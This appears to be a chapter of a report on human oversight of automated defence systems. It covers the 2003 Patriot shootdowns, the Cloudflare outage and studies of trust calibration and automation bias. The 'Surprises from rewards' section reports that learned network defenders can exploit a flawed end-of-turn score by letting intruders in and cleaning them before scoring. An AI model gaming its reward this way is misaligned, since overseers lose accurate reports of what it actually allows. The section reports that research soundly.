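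### The Tornado

Both Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003 began with a wrong classification by written rules, but only the second involved confusion about modes.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted friend-or-foe equipment before it took off from Kuwait on 22 March 2003 and found it working. There is no firm evidence that the equipment answered any challenge during the mission. The inquiry thought the equipment had most likely lost power, in a way that may give no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without the equipment, but the crew had no reason to use it.

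The Tornado came back as the second of a pair, at the published speed and height, and began to descend towards its base. The descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The battery's screen displayed a symbol for a missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an encrypted challenge and got no reply. They could not try the simpler unencrypted code that every coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it into their equipment.

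The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A minute is a long time compared with the driving experiments, and the crew would have used it best by continuing to watch the track. But if the track had been a real missile, they could have been killed while they watched, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

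US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. It blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and a return route planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were. The British explanation is more convincing because some transponders were bound to fail in a campaign of 41,000 sorties, and a defence that shoots down an aircraft whenever one fails is itself flawed. The inquiry also faulted the RAF's own equipment and instructions, so it did not simply blame the Americans.

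The crew made no mode error, because they intended to fire at the track in front of them. They also found nothing odd in the system's behavior at the time. The British investigators could name the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones, which they could not have done with a learned classifier.

### The F/A-18

According to Hawley, after the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before the system engaged anything. Units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers in standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

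On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the command centre above it marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary, which says the operators then became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

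The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Published accounts of the incident disagree about what the batteries tracked. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. On this account there was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the jet while searching for one. According to Central Command's summary, the batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile, but the summary does not explain how. Crews knew about false tracks. According to a news story preserved in the AI Incident Database, an embedded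 journalist had watched Patriot operators wonder whether an incoming missile was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". If interference reached both batteries, the second report was much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

The accounts also disagree about the order. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered two missiles launched, while in the Center for Naval Analyses report quoted earlier, an operator approved the engagement. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news story and a weak source, quotes the summary as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's version, in which nobody consciously approved a launch. It could also explain the Post's version, since a reporter could easily have mistaken an order to launch status for an order to launch.

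### How the safeguard became a trap

The table shows what the system does with a track it has classified as a hostile missile.

| Engagement mode | Launchers in standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing | Fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic | Nothing | Fires unless an operator stops it |

Standby kept the launchers from firing, but it also hid which mode the system was in. The system behaved the same in either mode until someone took the launchers out of standby, so its behaviour gave the crews no reminder that it was still in automatic.

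Lifting it also differed from giving approval in consent mode, where a person approves one engagement against one track. "Bring your launchers to ready" is a general order about equipment, but it released the system to fire at anything it had already classified as a missile. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been harmless. The person who gave it was at battalion level, away from the consoles of the batteries whose mode determined the order's effect.

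In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley calls standby a poor way to prevent automatic engagements and describes its replacement, a feature called Weapon Safe. Under Weapon Safe, operators have to consent explicitly to the engagement of a track, so the action that releases the missile is also the one that approves the target. (The article says that units adopted standby after both shootdowns. Hawley's account of 2017, the more detailed one, has them adopting it after the first.)

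The immediate response in 2003 was cruder. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. As Hawley notes, a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how the new rule would have affected the defence against them.

### Who was at fault

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against allied aircraft, which gives the 18% friendly-fire rate in Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 52%, even if the 11 were a random sample. The 18% is also a share of engagements, not of all the aircraft Patriot units observed. Two losses in 41,000 sorties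 is about one in 20,000, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, estimated that the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

The Army's board of inquiry blamed the crews but also criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and thought the system too lethal for people with so little training. Earlier field tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley, the developers had not fully fixed the problem, and crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Defense Science Board also found Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft and asked for more operator control.

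The Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the reasoning hindsight bias. The crews had done what they were trained to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to believe in the system. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so the recommendation was apparently not carried out.

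Hawley has a stake in this judgment, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. But the timing supports him. White's father said that the interceptors destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to realise that an order to prepare had started an attack, work out that the target might be friendly, and get an abort command to the battery. Drivers in the experiments described earlier needed about that long just to understand a simple traffic scene. The order is easier to fault than the failure to abort. The NBC rewrite quotes a finding that the centre violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status", but does not specify which ones. Even so, a system in which an order to prepare starts an attack will eventually lead someone to start one by mistake.

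Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two ways of explaining automation surprises. The first measures an individual's thinking against a norm, and the second looks at how people and machines jointly make sense of a situation. The proposed reprimand belongs to the first approach, and Hawley's dissent is closer to the second. The second seems more useful for preventing another case, because a reprimand would have left the launcher control unchanged.

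### Systems without named modes

Patriot's tactical director could have found out what the order meant by asking the batteries which mode they were in. The operator of a learned system may have no such question to ask. A trained policy can change its behaviour sharply between two situations that look alike to a person. This is in effect a mode change, but it has no name and no indicator shows it.

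Foley and Highnam's controller is partly an exception, because its designers could in principle have displayed which of its two specialist agents was active. An analyst would then at least know when the other agent had taken over. A single neural network that has learned both styles of defence has no such handover to display.

Updates create a similar problem over a longer period. Suppose an analyst has watched a system isolate 3,000 computers without a mistake. A common statistical rule divides three by the number of clean trials, which gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. If engineers retrain the model after every 300 isolations, the analyst can never use the current version's record alone to show, with the same confidence, that its error rate is below 1%. Ignoring earlier versions is strict, because most updates probably change little, but the analyst may not notice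 an update that matters until the system does something unexpected.

### Surprises from rewards

A badly chosen reward can produce an agent that scores well in training and behaves strangely afterwards. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tests this on learned defenders of simulated networks. The paper starts from a flaw in the usual scoring, which calculates the reward only at the end of each simulated turn. If two computers are already compromised and an attacker takes over a third, but the defender cleans the third before the turn ends, the score records only two. An agent that keeps letting intruders in and removing them can therefore score as well as one that keeps them out.

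Bates and colleagues instead counted the largest number of compromised computers at any point in the turn. They trained agents with five kinds of reward in simulated networks of 2 to 50 computers, repeating the training 25 times for each set-up. The right-hand column covers only the 50-computer network with the attacker moving first.

| What the agent is rewarded or penalised for | Average number compromised | Training runs that found the best possible defence |
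|---|---|---|
| +1 if no computer is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 25 of 25 |
| +1 if no computer is compromised | 2.69 | 25 of 25 |
| −1 per compromised computer, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 0 of 25 |
| −1 per compromised computer | 6.29 | 0 of 25 |
| −1 only if all computers are compromised | 10.29 | 0 of 25 |

The detailed rewards in the middle rows produced worse defenders than a single point for a clean network, although they look more informative and resemble the rewards engineers normally use. The last row shows that simplicity alone was not enough. An agent penalised only for total defeat has less to learn from as it improves, because total defeat becomes rare.

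The behaviour can also look odd in a second simulator, which has 13 computers in three zones. Agents trained on its standard rewards let the attacker gain privileged access to machines in the enterprise zone about 22 times per episode, and to machines in the more sensitive operational zone about 8 times. The figures were 1.3 and 0.3 for agents rewarded simply for keeping the attacker among ordinary users' machines, with none compromised. The standard agents protected the most important server better, with the attacker disrupting it 0.03 times per episode, against 0.28 for the other agents.

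A supervisor watching a standard agent would see the intruder take over machine after machine while the agent guarded one server. The agent might look broken, although it was doing what training had favoured. The summed differences make the standard agent the better choice only if one disruption of the server does more harm than about 113 of the other intrusions, which might be true of a server that controls a power station.

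Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards by default, but their results in this simulator were mixed. Average scores were close, at 1.29 compromised computers with the simple reward and 1.41 with the standard one. In the worst 5% of cases, the simple reward did worse, with 3.11 compromised computers against 2.02.

A supervisor also could not have predicted the agents' habits by reading the rewards. The standard rewards penalize the agent for restoring a computer, and the simple ones do not. Agents trained without the penalty restored computers less often, although the earlier threshold calculation suggests they would do it constantly. The likely reason is that an agent gets one action per turn, so restoring a computer keeps it from doing something more useful, such as placing a decoy.

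The timing of attacks could also surprise an analyst. Real attackers don't take turns, and every kind of agent did much worse in tests that randomised who moved first. Averaged over all network sizes, the number of compromised computers rose from 0.90 when the attacker always moved first to 4.50 when the order was random for agents with the best reward, and from 5.65 to 13.24 for those with the most detailed reward. An analyst who had learned what to expect from tests with a fixed order would have been badly misled.

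No people supervised these agents, so the experiments show how rewards shape behaviour but not how often a supervisor would be surprised. The more accurate score also depends on information that only a simulator has, so an analyst on a real network could not use it to check what the agent was letting through.

### The Cloudflare outage

On 18 November 2025, a fault in a learned defence already in service at Cloudflare took down many websites. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, and part of its job is to block unwanted automated traffic. A machine-learning model scores every request for how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers set rules that block requests with bad scores. The model relies on a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses. Cloudflare regenerates the file every five minutes to keep up with new attacks.

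Cloudflare (2025) published its own account the same day. At 11:05 GMT engineers changed the permissions on a database. As a side effect, the query that builds the feature file began to return duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in length. The software that reads the file had room for 200 features, which seemed ample when the model used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and visitors got error pages.

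Engineers reasonably suspected an attack at first, because the network kept recovering and failing again, which an internal fault rarely causes. The network did this because the permissions change had reached only some of the database's machines, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which machine had built it. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on entirely separate infrastructure, also went down at the same time by coincidence, and the company had recently faced a series of very large attacks.

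An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline, and engineers began investigating a minute later. They weren't confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. They stopped new files from going out at 14:24 and had a good one in place everywhere by 14:30. They spent more than two of the three hours between the first errors and the main repair finding out what was wrong.

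ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, independently confirmed part of this. It saw failures begin at about 11:30 and found that they came from Cloudflare's servers rather than broken connections. It traced them to the point where the bot detector evaluated requests. But it relied on Cloudflare's review for the internal cause, so the explanation involving the database and the oversized file comes only from Cloudflare, though it is detailed and embarrassing enough to be believable.

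On Cloudflare's newer software, the program around the model crashed before the model could score a request. The older software kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as the mark of a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people. An analyst at one of those companies might have thought that the model had gone wrong or that bots were flooding the site. The zero meant that the score was missing, not that the model had misjudged the traffic, so retraining the model would not have helped. The case is evidence about the process that keeps a learned system up to date, and a rule-based filter with an automatically updated list could have failed in the same way.

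For much of the outage, customers who were not already logged in also could not reach their settings to turn the blocking off, because Cloudflare's login page depends on another of its bot checks, which had failed too. In response, the company plans to add more global kill switches, which would let its engineers turn off a feature across the whole network at once.

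## Trust that matches the system's reliability

Supervisors cannot investigate every decision that looks odd, and how readily they question a system depends partly on how much they trust it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the standard review of the subject, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. A Patriot operator who lets the system fire without checking the track is relying on it, whether or not they trust it.

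Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator in veto mode who distrusts a classification but runs out of time relies on the system anyway. Another may trust an aid but not use it, because setting it up takes too much effort.

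In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

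Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse of automation on false alarms, which designers often cause by overlooking how rare the real event is. Suppose a network defence detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, about 99 alarms in 100 are false, so an analyst has good reason to start ignoring them.

Two narrower terms describe how people respond to a machine's advice. Automation bias means following wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice.

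Lee and See also sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Operators have little information about how a learned system works, so they have to base their trust on the designers' intentions and a track record that retraining may have made outdated.

### The right average and the right cases

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. An operator deciding whether to override needs a more specific match, between reliance and the system's reliability in the case at hand.

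Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right. An operator who trusts it 95% of the time, stopping 50 decisions at random, looks perfectly calibrated. But on average the operator catches 2.5 errors and spoils 47.5 correct decisions, so the number of right outcomes falls from 950 to 905.

Now suppose that 40 of the 50 errors fall among 100 tracks that did not answer a friend-or-foe challenge. The system is right on 60% of those tracks and 99% of the rest. If a wrong action is nine times as harmful as a needless stop, the operator should intervene, under the cost rule, when the chance of error exceeds 10%. An operator who knows only that the system errs 5% of the time would never intervene, while one who knows that errors are concentrated in these 100 tracks would stop them all, preventing 40 errors and making 60 needless stops. The net reduction in harm is equivalent to avoiding 300 needless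 stops.

Lee and See have three terms for this finer match. Trust has high resolution if it changes as much as the automation's capability does. It has high functional specificity if it differs between the parts and modes of a system, and high temporal specificity if it follows changes from moment to moment. The crew of USS Gettysburg needed high temporal specificity. Their trust in a missing friend-or-foe reply should have dropped when the equipment developed its fault, but nobody had told them about it.

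Experience may not teach people where a system is weak, though the evidence here comes from medicine. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) asked 418 people in the UK to each rate 15 predictions by a real neural network trained to recognise skin cancer. It found no evidence that their trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. Telling people about the network's limitations had only a small and inconsistent effect on their ratings of individual cases, and no effect on their general trust after adjustment for differences between the groups.

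The result is less discouraging than it sounds. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from, and the statistical models for measuring calibration case by case did not work. Ventura and colleagues also compared people's ratings with the network's accuracy over a whole set of cases. A person whose ratings averaged 70% on a set in which 70% of the predictions were right would count as calibrated even if they had given their highest ratings to the wrong ones.

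The lack of feedback does resemble defence work, though. A crew that shoots something down far out to sea may never find out what it was, and an analyst who leaves a laptop isolated may never learn whether an intruder had reached it.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how future officers treat machine advice. In May 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on identifying aircraft. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, they included only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

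Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. Ten test rounds followed, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds, and the last five were harder than the first five. After most of their answers, a supposed teammate offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

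The experimenters randomly varied whether this teammate was described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether its advice was right or wrong. The advice was scripted and the AI was only a label, so the experiment shows how people treat advice they believe comes from an algorithm, not how they work with a real learned classifier.

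The main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, a statistically clear difference. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

The cadets' results also show that trust in AI can differ from reliance on it. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on an index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but changed their answers much less often after receiving advice.

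The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Across all rounds, they changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, which is fair for overall calibration. But well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the description could not help a cadet decide which advice to reject.

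### What the percentages count

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 such trials, and the public did so in 143 of 1,592. Counting only the trials with wrong advice would roughly double both rates.

Kahn and colleagues also analysed the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, accuracy in the practice rounds, background in AI and attitudes to it. Cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These rates are higher than the first pair of figures mostly because the denominator is smaller. If exactly half the advice was wrong, the unadjusted rates would be 7.8% and 18.0%.

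The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not change their answer, which seems to include people whose answer was already right. If half the advice was correct, cadets "rejected" 89% of the correct advice and the public 90%, which is far too much to attribute to distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

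*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, uses a cleaner method, measuring whether people relied on the advice appropriately only in cases where their first answer disagreed with it. A rough version of that calculation is possible for the West Point data, assuming that half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public).

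| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that contradicted the first answer | 59 trials | 382 trials |
| Share of it accepted | 49% | 20% |
| Wrong advice that contradicted the first answer | 199 trials | 414 trials |
| Share of it accepted | 10% | 35% |

On these assumptions, the cadets did better in both respects, and the tie on algorithm aversion comes from how the trials were counted. The 49% is uncertain because it rests on about 29 changed answers and would change considerably if slightly more or less than half the advice was correct. Answers under a time limit were probably also less accurate than those in practice. Still, the published tie is weak evidence that military education has no effect on algorithm aversion.

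It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The public's 52% is close to guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But in the adjusted analysis, accuracy in practice did not predict who followed wrong advice, although five rounds are a noisy measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets benefit from their training and from knowing more about AI. The second idea comes from the 2022 survey of 9,000 adults that supplied the public sample (Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). In that survey, people with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice, people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. In the West Point analysis, however, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. That analysis looked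 for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve, but the explanation is still a guess.

The comparison has other limits. The two surveys were three years apart, and AI chatbots came into wide use in between. Because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, the experiment could not test the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. That form may matter more for a supervisor in veto mode. Cadets are also students, who have not spent months watching a classifier be right and growing complacent as a result.

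Kahn and colleagues also cite USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The official investigation does not support this, since Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The crew ignored a correct altitude reading, which is a slightly different mistake from rejecting correct advice.

### Time pressure and machine advice

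Every West Point participant worked under time pressure, so the experiment cannot show what effect that pressure had. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2004 that time pressure makes automation bias worse. In Cummings's account, once a computer has offered a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it, and looking takes time they don't have. Cummings therefore advised against high levels of automation for time-critical decisions in changing conditions, where no decision aid can be perfectly reliable.

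That argument is plausible, but experiments only partly support it. In one by Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, participants matched missiles to missions under deadlines that tightened towards the end. They used the automation more often under pressure, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test. Participants acted as doctors to sick aliens and used a set of rules to work out which medicine each alien needed. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation before answering. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. On-screen timers created the time pressure.

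In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed work. When advice came first, they agreed with bad recommendations (wrong or second-best) 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. After working with a timer, people kept up the faster pace without one, which may have hidden an effect of time pressure.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked either with timers throughout or with none. The table shows how the results changed under time pressure. In the score, the best medicine earns full marks and the second-best earns half.

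| | Agreed with bad advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 |
| Advice before answering | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 |
| Advice after answering | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 |

When the advice came first, time pressure clearly increased agreement with bad advice, from 41% to 59%. Yet these participants' average score hardly fell, while that of people working without advice fell a lot. Relying on an AI that was usually right was a sensible way to save time. But a defensive system already supplies the usual answer, and its supervisor is there for the cases in which it is wrong, so for that job the increase is a serious problem.

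Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* used time limits much closer to those of missile defence. People had 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen an X-ray image of luggage. Time pressure made their decisions worse. An aid reduced this effect, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, although the researchers had reason to think that hurried people might rely more on a good aid and so do better. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, as the weak inspectors with a strong classifier did in Douer and Meyer's study.

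*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a more recent study of AI advice in pathology, is consistent with Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. It measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first estimates 20%, gets 40% from the AI and settles on 30% has moved halfway, which scores 0.5. The average across 28 participants was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. The score includes reliance on both good and bad advice, so the increase does not show that people made more mistakes.

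Other evidence suggests the opposite. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people also answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. Shortening the time they initially had to look at the problem had no consistent effect.

Part of the disagreement may come from what happens when time runs out. In an experiment like Cao's, a person who has no time to reconsider keeps their own answer, whereas in veto mode the machine's decision stands unless the operator stops it. A shorter deadline could therefore increase reliance on a missile defence even if it made every operator more sceptical, because the system could act before a sceptical operator had decided to veto. None of these experiments tested a veto with a deadline.

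Asking for a person's own judgement first seems to help, but it is slow. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle under time pressure than showing the advice first. That delay is too long for an operator with 5 seconds to decide, but not for an analyst reviewing a quarantined server.

People also differed fairly consistently in how much they overrelied on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would overrely in the second half of a session from who had done so in the first. In the second experiment, the half of participants who overrelied less scored better than the AI alone, with or without time pressure, while the other half generally did not.

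Personality questionnaires barely predicted which half a person would fall into. Lee and See mention a more surprising result from 1993, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale noticed 53% of a reliable system's failures and people who scored low noticed 19%. Watching how candidates respond to wrong advice is a better way to choose operators than asking how much they trust machines.

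### Is calibration the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have applied the idea of trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. One of their complaints is that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions, even though the two are different.

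Two operators might each let a defensive system make a wrong launch, one because they believed its classification and the other because they doubted it but could not finish checking in time. Researchers who recorded only the operators' actions would conclude that both trusted the system too much, and their commander might send both on a course about the limits of AI. The course could help the first operator, but the second needs more time, fewer tracks or a quicker override control.

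Trust is difficult to measure by asking people about it directly. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate, for each prediction, how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Questionnaire answers can still differ from behaviour. The West Point cadets, for example, said they trusted AI about as much as the public did but followed it less. Lee and See separated attitude from behaviour in 2004, so researchers can address this problem by measuring both and reporting them separately, without giving up on calibration.

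Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration makes sense only if there is a right answer to compare trust with, the system's reliability stays stable long enough to measure, and everyone already knows the options. Decision theorists call problems that meet these conditions small worlds. In a large world, some possible outcomes are unknown or the goals are unsettled. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shortest, gets caught in a storm there and is hurt. Whether the hiker was right to trust the AI about distance is irrelevant to what went wrong.

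They concede that calibration is useful in small worlds, and much of air defence looks like one. A track is either a hostile missile or it isn't, the crew can fire or hold fire, and investigators can often establish afterwards what it was. The friendly-fire cases suggest that crews would have benefited greatly from knowing how often a missile label was wrong for a descending track with no transponder reply.

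In some of the cases that most need an override, the operator can't tell how reliable the system is. The Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 had no reason to question his display, which was 105 degrees out of line, because he did not know such an error was possible. Similarly, a classifier's past performance doesn't show how well it will handle a new method of fooling it.

Benk and Sokol also point out that relying on a machine is only one way to cope with uncertainty. People can follow rules, take small steps or fall back on routines, and they often choose such a strategy before the decision arises so that they have less to think about when it does. The US Army did this when it required Patriot crews to engage aircraft manually. A crew following that rule does not have to judge in a few seconds how far to trust the classification of a particular jet, because the Army has already made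 that judgement based on where the system had failed.

Such a rule still depends on somebody knowing where the system fails, so following the critique would mostly change who calibrates trust and when. Commanders and engineers can do much of this work in advance, with months of data. The operator still has to notice when the present situation differs from the one the rule was written for. How often operators rely on the system is a poor measure of whether they can do that. A better measure is whether they stop the system's wrong decisions and leave the right ones alone.

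### Estimating trust while the system runs

Some researchers want software to check and correct an operator's trust during the work. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a prototype built around a chatbot. The prototype keeps running estimates, between 0 and 1, of how trustworthy the machine is and how much the person trusts it, and compares the two at every step.

To calculate the machine's estimate, the software divides the evidence into three parts: for trustworthiness, against it, and undecided. It then adds the first part to half of the third. At the start of each session, the parts were 0.85, 0 and 0.15, so the estimate was 0.925. When pieces of evidence conflict, another formula shares the conflicting weight between them, so that a serious fault still counts even when there are many good results.

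The estimate of human trust depends mostly on whether the person accepts the chatbot's answers, with about 15% of the weight on ratings that the person fills in after each one. The software then calculates

gap = human trust − machine trustworthiness

A gap above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, counts as over-trust, and the screen shows a warning to check the output carefully. A gap below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust, and the screen shows a message encouraging the person to rely on the system.

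Ding and colleagues tried this with 15 people, who worked on hiring, financial and legal tasks, 144 steps in total. The chatbot ran on a real language model, but a hidden human observer planted the faults and entered the evidence about the machine, so the software did not detect errors by itself. They present the trial as a test of the prototype, not of its users.

The prototype's starting figure of 0.925 was the language model's score on a general knowledge test, which had little to do with the tasks. Participants' initial trust ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so the software classed all 15 as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. With the intended thresholds, it would have flagged something to correct on 103 of the 144 steps.

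The warnings also had very little effect. When the software detected over-trust and showed only its standard warning, the estimate of human trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. When the chatbot's answers got worse, the trust estimate stayed the same on 16 of 25. Fixing a faulty answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but mainly because the machine's estimate went up, and in three of them the person's trust went up too.

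A computer can do this arithmetic in a fraction of a second, so calculation speed would not be an obstacle in missile defence. The human is the slower part. In one legal session, a planted fault cut the machine's estimate to 0.49 while the participant's was 0.88. The participant's estimate fell to 0.65 only at the next step, after they had read and rated the faulty answer. In missile defence, the operator's rating would come too late, after the launch.

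An operator in veto mode gives the software almost no evidence of how much they trust the system. An operator who does not intervene may trust it completely, may be checking the track or may be looking at another screen. If overrides happen only a few times a year, the software cannot learn much from them either. Planting errors in drills would supply more data, though mostly between engagements.

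The comparison also requires the software to know within seconds that an operator is trusting a wrong classification. It can know this only if it has evidence that the classification is doubtful, and it could then show that evidence to the operator immediately or hold the launch for approval. An estimate of the operator's trust therefore adds little. If the software lacks such evidence, it will report no problem when the operator most needs a warning.

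The idea looks more promising over hours or weeks. Swaroop and colleagues found that people's tendency to overrely is stable, which suggests that a few sessions might be enough to identify an analyst who almost never questions the software. In their exploratory results, overreliant participants under time pressure scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. A network defence could therefore ask such analysts for their own assessment before showing the software's, but only for incidents where a minute's delay is acceptable.

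## What the operator should be shown

A good display helps the operator tell the system's wrong decisions from its right ones in time to act. In signal detection theory, this means raising the operator's sensitivity, or d′. Many additions to a screen only shift the operator's criterion, the threshold for overriding, so they reduce missed errors by increasing false overrides, or the reverse.

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Most experiments on transparency used simulated advisers with scripted errors, not learned models. These experiments show how people use this information, but not whether a learned system can supply it.

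### Confidence scores

The simplest addition is the classifier's confidence score for each label. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that about 90 of every 100 tracks scored at 90% have the correct label. An operator could use a calibrated score directly in the cost rule and, at the nine-to-one costs used earlier, intervene whenever the score fell below 90%.

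Neural networks are often overconfident after training. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that engineers could largely correct this by dividing a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using data held back from training. But the correction works only while conditions in the airspace resemble those in the held-back data.

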